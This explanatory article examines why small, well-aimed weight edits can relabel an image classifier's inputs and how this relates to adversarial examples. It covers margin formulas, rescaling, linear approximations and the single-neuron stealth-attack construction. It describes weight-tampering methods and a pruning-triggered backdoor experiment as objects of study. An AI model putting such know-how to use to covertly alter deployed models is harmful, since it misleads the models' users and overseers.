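# Why small weight changes can relabel an image classifier's inputs, and how this relates to adversarial examples

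## Margins, weights and what counts as a small change

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat", "dog" or "fox". Most modern classifiers are neural networks. How a network labels a picture depends on its weights, which are numbers, often many millions of them, that training adjusts until the network labels a large set of example pictures correctly. Someone who edits the weights after training can often make the network give a chosen picture a chosen wrong label. The edit can be small if it is well aimed, and most of the network's other predictions stay the same. Relabelling means changing a picture's label in this way, without altering the picture. It resembles adversarial examples, an older and better-known weakness in which a barely visible change to the picture makes an unedited network give the wrong label.

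There are three main explanations for why a small weight change can relabel an input. One is that many tiny changes add up. Another is that a network represents each picture with so many features that a single neuron can respond to that picture and hardly any other. The third is that relabelling relies on the same sensitivity as adversarial examples. All three depend on what counts as a small change, and for ordinary networks the obvious way of measuring size can mislead.

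### From pixels to logits

Neural networks are built from neurons. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2025) defines a neuron as a function that multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed activation function to the sum. One widely used activation function, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. A layer is a set of neurons that share the same inputs, so its weights form a matrix with one row for each neuron.

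Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, write the whole network as a chain of such layers. The picture enters as a list of pixel values $z_0$. Layer $l$ turns the list it receives into a new one, $z_l = \sigma(W_l z_{l-1})$, where $W_l$ is the weight matrix and $\sigma$ the activation function. The list that a layer receives for a given picture is its feature vector. The last layer has no activation function, and its outputs $y$ are the logits, one score for each class. The class with the highest logit is the prediction. If $t$ is the correct class, the margin is

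$$\gamma = y_t - \max_{i \neq t} y_i,$$

the correct class's logit minus the best logit among the others. A positive margin means a correct prediction, and relabelling a correctly classified picture means driving its margin below zero.

Suppose the second layer of a two-layer network receives only two features, and a picture of a cat reaches it as the feature vector (3, 4). The layer's weights are (1, 0.5) for "cat", (−0.2, 0.9) for "dog" and (1.4, −0.8) for "fox". The logits are then 5, 3 and 1, so the network predicts "cat" with a margin of 2. Adding 0.3 and 0.4 to the two "dog" weights raises the "dog" logit by 0.3 × 3 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.5, to 5.5. The margin drops to −0.5, and the network now predicts "dog".

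Any such change added to a trained network's weights is called a weight perturbation. This one is also a rank-one change, meaning that it is the product of one column vector and one row vector. The column (0, 1, 0) selects the "dog" row, and the row (0.3, 0.4) is what the edit adds to it. A negative margin guarantees only that some wrong class has the highest logit. For the network to label this cat a fox, the "fox" logit would have to rise by more than 4 relative to the "cat" logit and also exceed the "dog" logit.

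### Three claims that need separate evidence

The claim that "a small weight change relabelled the image" can mean several things, and each needs its own evidence.

The weakest version of the claim is that, for a given picture, some small weight change flips the label. Evans and Tanner derived the smallest such change exactly for a single layer, provided the layers after it are locally invertible. They also tested the idea on a five-layer network that sorts points in a plane into four classes. Retraining any one layer, with the other four frozen, was enough to flip the label of a chosen point.

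A stronger reading also requires the other predictions to stay the same. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Fault Sneaking Attack* that this is not automatic, because altering the weights affects every input to the network, whereas altering one picture affects only that picture. In the toy network, a second cat picture with features (4, 2) is still labelled "cat" after the edit, with logits of 5 for "cat", 3 for "dog" and 4 for "fox". A third, with features (2, 3), had logits of 3.5 for "cat" and 2.3 for "dog", but the edit raises "dog" to 4.1, so the picture changes label even though it was not the target. Such changes in the predictions for inputs other than the one being relabelled are side effects.

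Papers differ in how strictly they require other inputs to stay unchanged. Zhao and colleagues change the labels of some pictures on a list and require the rest of the list to keep theirs. Evans and Tanner set a stricter condition, that the logits of the other inputs do not change at all. Neither condition covers pictures outside the list, so claims about those have to rest on accuracy on a separate test set. There is some reason to expect that selective edits are possible, because networks are usually overparameterised, meaning that they have more weights than they need to fit the training set, and many different settings of the weights then fit the same examples. But this does not guarantee that a small edit can reach a suitable setting.

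The direction of a weight change also matters, because a random change the same size as a well-aimed one usually leaves the label alone. The clearest evidence comes from *Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Neural Networks* (2020), in which Sun, Zhang and colleagues moved every weight of ResNet-34, a standard image network, up or down by 0.001. The unchanged network correctly labelled 72.5 per cent of their evaluation pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. When they picked the signs at random, accuracy stayed within 0.1 points of that figure. They then took the signs from the gradient of the loss, where the loss is the measure of error that training minimises and its gradient is the direction in weight space along which it rises fastest. Accuracy fell to 22.2 per cent. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, the aimed change cut accuracy from 94.3 to 36.1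 per cent, and the random one again had no measurable effect.

In a space with $k$ dimensions, one for each weight, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction fixed in advance, and the cosine of the angle between them is typically about $1/\sqrt{k}$ in size. With a million weights, a small random step therefore has roughly a thousandth of the effect of an equally long step along the gradient. Sun and colleagues prove a version of this and conclude that random trials are a poor way to find a network's weak points.

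Their experiment measured accuracy over a whole dataset, so it is not direct evidence about relabelling a single picture. The geometric argument still applies, because the margin of a single picture also has a gradient. Random changes are harmless only if they are small enough. With steps of 0.01 instead of 0.001, random signs alone reduced ResNet-34's accuracy to 30.3 per cent.

### Changing the picture instead

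An input perturbation is a change to the image that leaves the weights fixed. An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered by a small amount so that the network misclassifies it. How the alteration is chosen matters as much as its size. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes these perturbations as "small but intentionally worst-case". An untargeted example can produce any wrong label, while a targeted one must produce a specific wrong label chosen beforehand. Targeted examples are at least as hard to make, because every targeted example also meets the requirement for an untargeted one.

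The term comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), whose formulation was already targeted. Given a picture $x$ and a label $l$, they looked for the perturbation $r$ with the smallest Euclidean norm such that the network assigns $l$ to $x + r$ and all pixel values stay between 0 and 1. They could only approximate this perturbation, but their approximations made AlexNet, a well-known network of the time, label several pictures "ostrich". The average distortion was about 0.0065.

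They also compared aimed and random changes to pictures, using a small network that classifies handwritten digits. Distortions aimed separately for each picture, averaging 0.058 per pixel, reduced the network's accuracy to zero. Random noise of 0.1 caused no errors, and noise of 0.3 caused errors on 5 per cent of pictures. The direction of a change therefore matters for pictures much as it does for weights.

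Targeted fragility is how easily a small change to the image or the weights can make a classifier give a chosen input a chosen label. Researchers reported the two forms about four years apart. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) credits Szegedy and colleagues with the first empirical observation of adversarial examples. For changes to the weights, Zhao and colleagues credit *Fault injection attack on deep neural network* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2017), whose method could introduce one misclassification at a time. "Fault injection" is a hardware security term for deliberately disturbing a device, for instance by corrupting the values in its memory.

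### Three measures of size

The usual measure of a weight perturbation is its Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Two other measures are the number of weights that change and the relative size of the change, which is its norm divided by the norm of the layer's weights.

Measures of the size of a weight change can disagree widely. Moving a million weights by 0.001 each gives a Euclidean norm of 1, and so does moving a single weight by 1. The right measure depends on the purpose. Zhao and colleagues count changed weights because altering each stored value takes an attacker effort, and they use the Euclidean norm when the aim is to disturb the network as little as possible. Changing only a few weights can still do great damage. When Sun and colleagues used the gradient to choose 100 weights of ResNet-34 and moved each by 1, accuracy on ImageNet fell to 0.1 per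 cent. Moving 100 randomly chosen weights by the same amount made no measurable difference.

### Why the Euclidean norm misleads

ReLU has a property that undermines the Euclidean norm. Multiply its input by a positive number and the output grows by the same factor, since positive values scale up and zeros stay zero. So if every weight in one layer (and every bias, if there are any) becomes ten times larger, the features it passes on become ten times larger too, and dividing the next layer's weights by ten cancels the effect exactly. The network has different weights and computes the same function. Applied to the toy network, this gives:

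| | Original network | First layer × 10, second layer ÷ 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature vector of the cat picture | (3, 4) | (30, 40) |
| Logits for cat, dog, fox | 5, 3, 1 | 5, 3, 1 |
| Change to the "dog" weights | (0.3, 0.4) | (0.03, 0.04) |
| Euclidean norm of the change | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Number of weights changed | 2 | 2 |
| Size relative to the layer | 23% | 23% |

The edit has the same effect in both columns, but its Euclidean norm is ten times smaller in the second column. A factor of a thousand would make it a thousand times smaller. In the first layer, the change needed becomes ten times larger.

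This matters most for comparisons between layers or between networks. In the five-layer network of Evans and Tanner, the smallest change that relabels the chosen point has norm 0.421 in the first layer and 0.104 in the fourth, so the fourth looks far more sensitive. But the network uses leaky ReLU, which scales in the same way as ReLU, so dividing the first layer by ten and multiplying the fourth by ten would turn the two figures into 0.042 and 1.04 without changing any of the network's predictions. The comparison of aimed and random changes by Sun and colleagues avoids this problem, because both changes start from the same weights and alter each weight by the same magnitude.

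The rescaling argument comes from *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017), which used it to question many researchers' belief that networks do better on new data when training ends in a flat region. A region is flat if the loss rises little when the weights move a given distance, and sharp if it rises a lot. Dinh and colleagues showed that a ReLU network at a minimum of the loss can be rescaled to be as sharp as one likes while still computing the same function. One construction shrinks the first layer until its norm is no larger than the step that the sharpness measure allows. A single step can then set the layer's weights to zero, so that the network gives every picture the same output. They could not find a similar failure for a version of sharpness measured only along randomly chosen directions. The argument shows that raw distances may not be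 comparable between two networks, but not that training produces badly scaled layers.

Later work has mostly tried to fix the measure. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) multiplies flatness by the squared norm of the weights. Multiplying a layer's weights by ten divides the curvature of the loss by a hundred and multiplies the squared norm by a hundred, so the product doesn't change. This is the same idea as judging a change relative to its layer. *Relative Flatness and Generalization* (2020) proves that a related measure is also unchanged by finer rescalings, provided all the weights leading into any one neuron of the layer are multiplied by the same factor. But *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) still called the general problem unsolved, because rescaling neuron by neuron can change the measures again.

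The toy network shows how relative size fails in that case. Making only the first of the two features ten times larger and dividing its weights by ten leaves the logits at 5, 3 and 1. The feature vector becomes (30, 4), and adding about 0.082 and 0.011 to the "dog" weights raises that logit by the same 2.5 as before. This edit is about 6 per cent relative to the layer, compared with 23 per cent in the original network. Rescaling of this sort never changes the number of weights edited, but that number doesn't measure how far each weight moved.

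Images are less affected by this difficulty because pixel values come on a fixed scale, but they don't avoid it entirely. Dinh and colleagues note that routine preprocessing of the inputs changes how steeply the output responds to them, and that shifting an image by one to four pixels, which a viewer would barely notice, can produce a large Euclidean distance. The distance an image moved and the distance the weights moved are therefore in different units, and comparing them does not show which of the two is more fragile.

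## First view: many small weight changes add up

A logit is a sum that depends on a very large number of weights. If every weight moves slightly in the direction that favours a wrong class, each change has little effect, but the effects all have the same sign and their total can exceed the margin. This is the simplest explanation of why small weight changes can relabel an input.

Goodfellow and colleagues made the same argument about changes to pictures. A neuron multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products, so changing each of $n$ inputs by a tiny fixed amount can shift the sum in proportion to $n$. Inputs and weights are interchangeable in this sum, so the argument also applies when the picture stays fixed and the weights change.

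### The smallest change, to first order

Let $\theta$ be the list of all the weights and $\gamma(\theta)$ the margin of one picture. For a small change $\Delta$,

$$\gamma(\theta + \Delta) \approx \gamma(\theta) + g \cdot \Delta,$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the margin with respect to the weights. It has one entry for each weight, the rate at which the margin changes as that weight moves, and $g \cdot \Delta$ adds up the contributions. Among all changes of a given length, the one pointing directly against $g$ lowers the margin most, by $\|g\|\,\|\Delta\|$. The margin therefore reaches zero when

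$$\|\Delta\| \approx \frac{\gamma}{\|g\|}.$$

This minimal change moves each weight in proportion to its influence, and no contribution cancels another. Having more weights helps only if each weight's influence doesn't shrink too fast as the network grows, which a later section discusses.

The formula gives the size of the smallest weight change that switches the label to the runner-up class. For a different chosen label, the formula uses the gap between the correct class's logit and the chosen class's logit. The result is then only a lower bound on the change needed, because a third class may still have the highest logit.

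The arithmetic is easiest in the final layer, where the logits are exactly linear in the weights. Suppose this layer receives 512 features and scores 10 classes, so that it has 5,120 weights. A picture arrives with a feature vector $z$ of norm 10 and a margin of 5. The margin is $(w_t - w_p)\cdot z$, where $w_t$ and $w_p$ are the rows of weights for the correct class and the runner-up. Its gradient is $z$ for the correct class's row, $-z$ for the runner-up's row and zero for the other eight, so the norm of the gradient is $\sqrt{2}\cdot 10$. The smallest change that brings the margin to zero has norm

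$$\frac{5}{\sqrt{2}\cdot 10} \approx 0.35.$$

This change subtracts $0.025z$ from the correct class's row and adds $0.025z$ to the runner-up's. The correct class's logit falls by 2.5 and the runner-up's rises by 2.5, which makes them equal. The change has rank one because both rows change by multiples of $z$. A typical feature is about 0.44 in size, so a typical weight in these two rows moves by 0.011, which lowers the margin by about 0.005. Together, the changes to the 1,024 weights in the two rows lower the margin by 5.

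The edit to the toy network in the previous section had norm 0.5, which was larger than necessary because it changed only the "dog" row and went past the boundary. Splitting the change between the "cat" and "dog" rows would have made the two logits equal with a change of norm $2/(\sqrt{2}\cdot 5)$, or about 0.28.

The same reasoning applies to layers deeper inside the network. *Neural Taylor Approximations* (2016) writes the gradient for a layer's weights as the product of the layer's input feature vector and the sensitivity of the network's output to that layer's output. A small change to a layer's weights can therefore have a large effect if the layer's input features are large or if later layers amplify its output. In a fully connected layer, where every neuron has its own weight for every input, the smallest weight change that relabels one picture is again rank one, to first order.

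### Chosen and random directions

A random change of norm 0.35, spread over all 5,120 weights of the example, moves each weight by about 0.005. The contributions now have random signs and mostly cancel. By the $1/\sqrt{k}$ rule given earlier, their combined effect is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{5120}$, or about 72, so the margin typically moves by $5/72$, or 0.07, and is as likely to rise as to fall. A typical random change would need a norm of about 25 to shift the margin by 5.

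Trying more random weight changes barely helps, because the largest draw from a bell curve grows very slowly with the number of draws. The best of 5,000 random changes of norm 0.35 would lower the margin by roughly 0.26. This fits the contrast Sun and colleagues found between aimed and random changes to ResNet-34.

The comparison also avoids the rescaling problem described earlier. Making the features ten times larger and the final layer's weights ten times smaller would cut the chosen change from 0.35 to 0.035, but a random change in that layer would shrink by the same factor.

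There is a similar gap between random and adversarial changes to pictures. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) compared random changes with the smallest adversarial change found for each picture. Even when the random changes were five times as long, they typically caused errors on fewer than 5 per cent of the pictures.

In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) studied partly random changes to a picture, which an adversary chooses freely within a randomly selected set of directions. Their bounds run from the random case to the worst case as the number of available directions grows, provided the boundary between classes does not curve too sharply. In the linear example, a random tenth of the weights typically carries a tenth of the squared gradient norm. An editor restricted to those weights would therefore need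 a change $\sqrt{10}$ times as long, about 1.1 instead of 0.35, which is still far below 25.

### The exact minimum for one layer

The first-order estimate is exact only in the final layer. Evans and Tanner derived an exact answer for changes to a single layer by working backwards from the desired logits.

Suppose an editor specifies the logits that a picture should have after the edit. If the later layers are locally invertible, each set of logits near the current one corresponds to a single nearby output of the layer being edited. The difference between the output that would produce the new logits and the present output is the preimage difference, $D$. The edit has to change the layer's response to the picture by exactly this amount. With the feature vectors of several pictures as the columns of a matrix $R$, and one column of $D$ for each picture, the condition and its smallest solution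 are

$$\Delta W R = D, \qquad \Delta W^* = D R^{\dagger}.$$

Here $R^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse of $R$, a substitute for the inverse that exists for any matrix. Every other solution is $D R^{\dagger}$ plus a matrix $Q$ that has no effect on any of the pictures in $R$. Because $Q$ is perpendicular to $D R^{\dagger}$, the sum is longer than $D R^{\dagger}$ alone, by Pythagoras' theorem.

For a single picture, the norm of the smallest change is $\|D\|/\|z\|$. In the final-layer example, $D$ lowers one logit by 2.5 and raises another by 2.5, so its norm is about 3.5. Dividing by $\|z\| = 10$ gives 0.35 again.

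The formula also shows why relabelling a few inputs needs only a low-rank change. The columns of $D$ are zero for every picture whose logits should stay the same. If only one picture's logits should change, $D$ has one non-zero column and the edit has rank one, even when $R$ contains thousands of other pictures. Relabelling $s$ pictures takes a change of rank at most $s$. A low-rank edit can still be large, because holding the other pictures' logits fixed can make it much larger, as a later section discusses.

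The result gives the minimum edit for only one specified set of logits. Many other sets would also give the picture a wrong label, and some might need a smaller edit. The result also requires the later layers to be invertible, but ReLU discards negative values and pooling layers merge several values into one. Evans and Tanner show that a workable substitute for the inverse still gives a valid edit in such networks, but the edit's size is then only an upper bound on the minimum.

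They tested the formula on the five-layer network described earlier. Its leaky ReLU passes on a fraction of each negative value instead of zero, so it remains invertible. For one point, they specified logits that lowered the correct class's score and raised the runner-up's, each by just over half the margin. They also retrained each layer alone to give the point the wrong label, penalizing the size of the weight change. The table lists the norm of the change from retraining at three penalty strengths.

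| Layer | Theoretical minimum | Weak penalty | Medium penalty | Strong penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.421 | 0.566, flipped | 0.043, no flip | 0.022, no flip |
| 2 | 0.198 | 0.654, flipped | 0.126, no flip | 0.074, no flip |
| 3 | 0.151 | 0.264, flipped | 0.130, no flip | 0.087, no flip |
| 4 | 0.104 | 0.195, flipped | 0.110, flipped | 0.090, no flip |
| 5 | 0.105 | 0.406, flipped | 0.112, flipped | 0.091, no flip |

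No change below the theoretical minimum flipped the label. In layers 4 and 5, the medium penalty flipped it with changes only about 6 per cent above that minimum. The weak penalty let training run well past the boundary, so its changes were much larger. These results support the formula well, but they come from a single point in a very small network.

### Spreading the change over several layers

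Allowing more layers to change can never raise the minimum change needed, because an editor can always leave the extra layers alone. Evans and Tanner prove the result this way, but their proof does not show how much the minimum falls, which the first-order estimate does. The squared gradient norm of the whole network is the sum of the squared gradient norms of its layers, so if ten layers are equally sensitive, changing all of them cuts the required change by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$, to about a third of what one layer would need. If one layer is far more sensitive than the others, changing the others as well reduces the required change only slightly.

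To measure the effect, Evans and Tanner trained a ten-layer network, 32 neurons wide and without activation functions, on 1,000 points. They then changed the label of one training point and retrained on the whole set, again penalising large changes. In one series they retrained a single layer, and in another the first $k$ layers together. The norm of the total change fell as $k$ grew, and retraining the first layer alone took a larger change than any other edit in either series.

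### A lower bound for whole networks

No exact formula exists for changes to several layers at once, but Evans and Tanner also prove a lower bound that covers them. It uses the network's Lipschitz constant with respect to its weights, $L$, which is the most that the list of logits can move per unit of weight change. Any change that makes the network misclassify a correctly labelled picture must satisfy

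$$\|\Delta\| \geq \frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{2}\,L}.$$

The factor $\sqrt{2}$ appears because the most efficient way to close the margin is to lower one logit and raise another by equal amounts. In the final-layer example, $L$ is the norm of the feature vector, 10, so the bound is 0.35, and the smallest change that relabels the input has exactly this size.

Bounds on the error caused by weight changes are looser for deeper networks. *Formalizing Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (Tsai, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) presents an earlier bound that lets every weight in a layer move by up to $\epsilon$. It adds up the largest error this can cause in each neuron, then follows that error through the later layers using the absolute sizes of their weights. The bound takes every contribution at its maximum, even though the worst cases at successive layers may be impossible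 to combine. Evans and Tanner consider such bounds far less precise than their own formula for a single layer.

Their own lower bound can be loose too. They trained a ResNet-18 to carry a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off. The network was meant to label pictures containing a white square correctly before pruning, which sets the smallest weights to zero, and to assign them to a fixed class afterwards. For one picture, the margin was 2.55 and the estimated Lipschitz constant about 564, so the bound is about 0.003. Pruning 16 per cent of the weights, a change of norm 0.073, lowered the margin to 1.23 without changing the label. The label changed at 17 per cent, a change of norm 0.091, which is nearly 30 times the bound.

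Much of this gap arises because pruning removes weights for being small, rather than following the gradient of this picture's margin. Pruning 17 per cent of the weights moved the margin by 5.4, from 2.55 to −2.83, which is about 7 per cent of the maximum the bound allows for a weight change of that length. A change aimed at this picture might have relabelled it at a much smaller norm, but the experiment did not measure this. Training had prepared the network for pruning, so pruning moved the margin far more than a random change of the same length would, which in a network with roughly 11 million weights would typically achieve no more than 0.03 per cent of the maximum.

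The value of 564 is also an estimate at the original weights, but the bound requires a constant that holds all the way from the original weights to the changed ones. If the network becomes more sensitive along the way, the true minimum could be below 0.003.

### Why a trainable network should be easy to relabel

Another, more general argument comes from how networks learn. A network starts with random weights and mislabels most of its training pictures. Gradient training relabels them through a long series of small weight changes, each chosen to raise the scores of the correct classes. A network whose logits hardly responded to such changes would have a gradient close to zero and could not have learned its labels. If this argument is right, it is hard to prevent small weight changes from relabelling inputs, because learning depends on the same responsiveness.

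In the final-layer example, if a single training step trains the network to assign the picture to the runner-up class, the gradient of cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, has a norm of about 14. The step multiplies this gradient by the learning rate, so a rate of 0.03 produces a weight change of norm 0.42, which is enough to relabel the picture. Ordinary training averages the gradient over a batch of often a hundred or more pictures, so each picture contributes much less to a step, but training also takes many thousands of steps.

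The gradient of the loss is small by the end of training, but this doesn't make the network resistant to further weight changes. With a margin of 5, the network is already over 99 per cent confident in the correct label, so the picture contributes a loss gradient of only about 0.1. The gradient of its margin is still 14.1, so the logits respond to the weights as strongly as before.

Some theorists go further and treat all of training as one small weight change. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) starts from the first-order expansion of a network's outputs around its initial weights. The error in this expansion is at most a constant times the squared length of the weight change. If that error is negligible, fitting the training set becomes a system of linear equations, with one unknown for each weight, and a pseudoinverse gives the smallest solution. This is Evans and Tanner's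 formula with the gradients of the outputs in place of the feature vectors. The blog post *Updating the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* uses the same approximation to argue that training large networks amounts to choosing among the many solutions of such a system. If small weight changes can fit an entire dataset, they should easily be able to change one label.

This version is stronger than the argument requires. A commenter on the post objected that a purely linear account can't explain how networks learn new features, because in that account the functions computed by individual neurons never change. *Fit without fear* (2021), which explains why very wide networks become nearly linear in their weights, also notes that gradient training could work without this property. Training requires the outputs to respond to small weight changes, but the response need not stay linear over large ones.

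Even the modest version of the argument doesn't guarantee that one small weight change will relabel a given picture, because the thousands of small steps in training can add up to a large change. A picture with a large margin and small features could still need a large change. For example, a margin of 50 with a feature vector of norm 1 would need a change of norm about 35 in the final layer's weights. Training also moves many pictures towards labels that fit a shared pattern, whereas relabelling moves one picture against that pattern. The argument makes sensitivity to small weight changes likely, but it gives no reason to expect the other pictures to keep their labels.

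### How far the linear approximation holds

The estimate $\gamma/\|g\|$ is reliable only if the margin keeps falling at its initial rate until it reaches zero. In a ReLU network, two things can change that rate.

The logits are not exactly linear in the weights, for two reasons. The first is that neurons switch on or off. Evans and Tanner note that as long as none do, the logits are exactly linear in the weights of any one layer. The second is that layers interact. *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes* (2024) shows that in a network without activation functions, all the curvature comes from pairs of weights in different layers. For example, in a chain of ten layers with one weight each, raising every weight by 1 per cent raises the output by 10.5 per cent, close to the linear prediction of 10. Raising every weight by 10 per cent raises the output by 159 per cent, well above the linear prediction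 of 100.

The five-layer test can be used to check whether the margin responds linearly to weight changes, because Evans and Tanner also list the margin after each retraining. If it does, a straight line through the results for the medium and strong penalties should reach a margin of zero at the theoretical minimum. The line does so for layers 3, 4 and 5, at 0.151, 0.104 and 0.105, matching the theory to three decimal places. For layer 2 it reaches zero at 0.174 instead of 0.198, and for layer 1 at about 0.63 instead of 0.421. The check is only rough, because the retrained changes need not all point the same way. But the pattern makes sense, since a change to an early layer passes through more activation functions on its way to the logits.

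Studies of training show that the approximation fails over longer distances. *Analytic expressions for the output evolution of a deep neural network* (2019) compared real training with its first-order prediction and found the prediction accurate only for wide networks with a special scaling of the weights, and only for a relatively small number of training steps. Bai, Krause and colleagues (2020), in *Taylorized Training*, found that adding higher-order terms brought the predictions closer to full training, including at the large learning rates common in practice. These comparisons provide little evidence about the approximation's accuracy for relabelling, because they start from random weights and follow the network through much of its learning, while relabelling starts from trained weights and may stop after a very short distance.

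*Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (Dufour, Gardès and colleagues, 2026) reports a more direct test, in which random noise was added to all seven billion weights of a language model. Such a model chooses each token, a word or piece of a word, by picking the highest logit, much as a classifier picks a class. With noise of 0.00025 per weight, the first-order estimate reproduced 97.5 per cent of the changes in the model's choices. It reproduced 89.7 per cent at 0.001, 47.2 per cent at 0.004 and 25.3 per cent at 0.006.

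Noise of only 0.001 per weight has a Euclidean norm of about 84 across seven billion weights. The linear estimate therefore remains useful over a considerable distance in random directions. The percentages include only changes that occurred, so they don't show how often the estimate predicted a change that didn't occur.

In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) claimed that many useful specialised models lie close to a trained model's weights and can be found by adding random noise to those weights. Dufour and colleagues re-examined this claim and got similar improvements on most reasoning tasks by leaving the weights alone and adding random numbers to the logits. Both methods kept the versions that did best on a small set of examples and combined their answers by vote. This fits the idea that small weight changes act mainly by shifting the logits, although it concerns improvements over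 whole tasks and not the relabelling of one input.

Tests in random directions may make a network look more linear than it is in chosen directions. A ReLU network divides its input space into many regions, and its output is exactly linear within each one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the path from an image towards an adversarial example crossed far more of these regions than a random path did. The paper concludes that this contradicts the linear explanation of adversarial examples. That conclusion is too strong if each crossing changes the slope only slightly, because the output could still be nearly linear along the whole path. But the finding is a reason not to assume that a network will respond as linearly to a chosen weight change as it does to random noise.

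*Hessian Surgery* (2026) moved the weights of a CIFAR-10 classifier along a few directions, chosen because the loss curves most sharply along them, and measured how the accuracy for each class changed. The response was close to linear over a nearly hundredfold range of step sizes, but its slope was only about 0.57 of the first-order prediction. If a single picture's margin responded in the same way, relabelling the picture would take a weight change about 1.75 times as large as estimated. The estimate is exact in the final-layer example, but an error of this size is plausible for hidden layers. The error is small compared with the factor of 72 that separates chosen from random changes in the example.

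## Second view: one neuron can single out one input

Unlike the first view, the second explains why the other pictures keep their labels. In a feature space with many dimensions, a single plane can often separate one feature vector from thousands of others. A ReLU neuron whose threshold lies on that plane responds to that one input and outputs zero for the rest. Tyukin, Higham and Gorban introduced this idea in *On Adversarial Examples and Stealth Attacks in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2020). Tyukin, Higham and colleagues strengthened the mathematics and tested the idea on image classifiers in *The Feasibility and Inevitability of Stealth Attacks* (2021).

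### How a neuron separates one input from the rest

A ReLU neuron outputs $\max(0,\, w\cdot z - b)$, where $z$ is the feature vector, $w$ the neuron's weights and $b$ a threshold. The points where $w \cdot z = b$ form a plane (a line if there are two features). The output is zero on one side of the plane and positive on the other.

The toy network from the first section shows how a threshold can limit a change to one picture. Changing the network's "dog" weights relabelled the cat picture at (3, 4), but it also relabelled another cat at (2, 3). Suppose instead that the network keeps its original weights and gains one neuron with weights (0.6, 0.8) and a threshold of 4.5. For the picture at (3, 4), the weighted sum is 5, so the neuron outputs 0.5. For the pictures at (4, 2) and (2, 3), the sums are 4 and 3.6, so it outputs zero. If the "dog" logit receives five times the neuron's output, it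 rises by 2.5 for the first picture, as before, and the other two pictures' logits don't change.

This works in two dimensions only because there are so few pictures. A picture at (6, 8) would also activate the neuron, and among thousands of pictures most would have neighbours on every side, so no line could cut them off. *Stochastic Separation Theorems* (2017) calls a set linearly separable if a plane can cut off each point from all the others. In high dimensions even large random sets usually have this property, because two random directions are almost perpendicular, so a point far from the centre has very few others beyond it. *One-Trial Correction of Legacy AI Systems and Stochastic Separation Theorems* (2016) gives a probability of about 0.996 that a plane can separate one point from a billion others when all are drawn uniformly from a ball in 50 dimensions. *Blessing of dimensionality*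 (2018) extends the result to several other distributions and to samples whose size grows exponentially with the dimension.

### The probability bound

Those theorems assume random data, but the features of real pictures are not random. In the 2021 theorem of Tyukin and colleagues, only the singled-out point has to be random. The other inputs can lie anywhere inside a ball, as long as the point is chosen independently of them.

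Let the ball have radius $R$ and contain the feature vectors of $M$ other inputs, each with $n$ features. Draw a random direction and take the point at distance $\delta R$ from the centre, where $\delta$ is at most 1. The neuron's weights point in the same direction. Suppose that no other input produces a weighted sum greater than a fraction $\gamma$ of the sum for the chosen point. A threshold halfway between that fraction and the full sum then keeps the neuron silent on all the other inputs and active on the chosen one. If some input has exactly the chosen feature vector, which the authors' formula treats as perfect accuracy, the probability of success is at least

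$$1 - M\,\frac{1}{2\sqrt{\pi}}\,\frac{\Gamma(n/2)}{\Gamma(n/2+1/2)}\,\frac{1}{\gamma\delta}\left(1-(\gamma\delta)^2\right)^{(n-1)/2}.$$

Here $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions, and the ratio of the two gamma terms is roughly $\sqrt{2/n}$.

The proof uses the fact that another input can cause a failure only if the cosine of the angle between it and the chosen point is greater than $\gamma\delta$. The directions that close to a given input form a cap on a sphere, and everything after $M$ in the formula is an upper limit on the cap's share of the sphere. Adding up the limits for all $M$ caps gives an upper limit on the chance of failure. Each cap's share shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows.

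The table works this out for 2,500 other inputs and $\gamma\delta = 0.3$, values close to those in one of the experiments below.

| Dimensions | Upper limit on one cap's share | Lower bound on success |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12% | −306 |
| 100 | 0.13% | −2.1 |
| 150 | 0.0097% | 0.76 |
| 200 | 0.00079% | 0.98 |

In 200 dimensions, the neuron singles out the chosen point with a probability of at least about 0.98. In 20 dimensions, the lower bound is −306, which is uninformative because a probability can't be below zero. The neuron could still single out the point, since the bound is for the worst case, in which the other inputs all lie at the edge of the ball and their caps never overlap.

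The bound depends on $\gamma\delta$ as well as on the number of dimensions. With $\gamma\delta = 0.9$ it is above 0.9999 even in 20 dimensions, and Tyukin and colleagues note that for any fixed dimension it approaches 1 as $\gamma\delta$ does. But a value of $\gamma\delta$ near 1 requires the input's features to lie near the edge of the ball and the neuron to have large weights. Their 2020 paper gives a simpler bound, $1 - M(1/2\gamma)^n$, for a point drawn at random from the whole ball, which is useful only if $M$ is smaller than $2^n$. Almost all the volume of a high-dimensional ball is near its surface, so a point drawn this way is usually far from the centre and easy to single out.

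### Tests on two image classifiers

Tyukin and colleagues first used a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with 87.56 per cent test accuracy. They added one neuron that received the 128 features near the end of the network, and counted an attempt as a success only if the neuron's output was exactly zero for all 1,000 pictures in a validation set. This is stricter than requiring the other pictures to keep their labels, because a weak response to a picture need not change its label. Thirteen of 20 attempts succeeded, but with so few attempts the underlying success rate could be anywhere from about 40 to 85 per cent.

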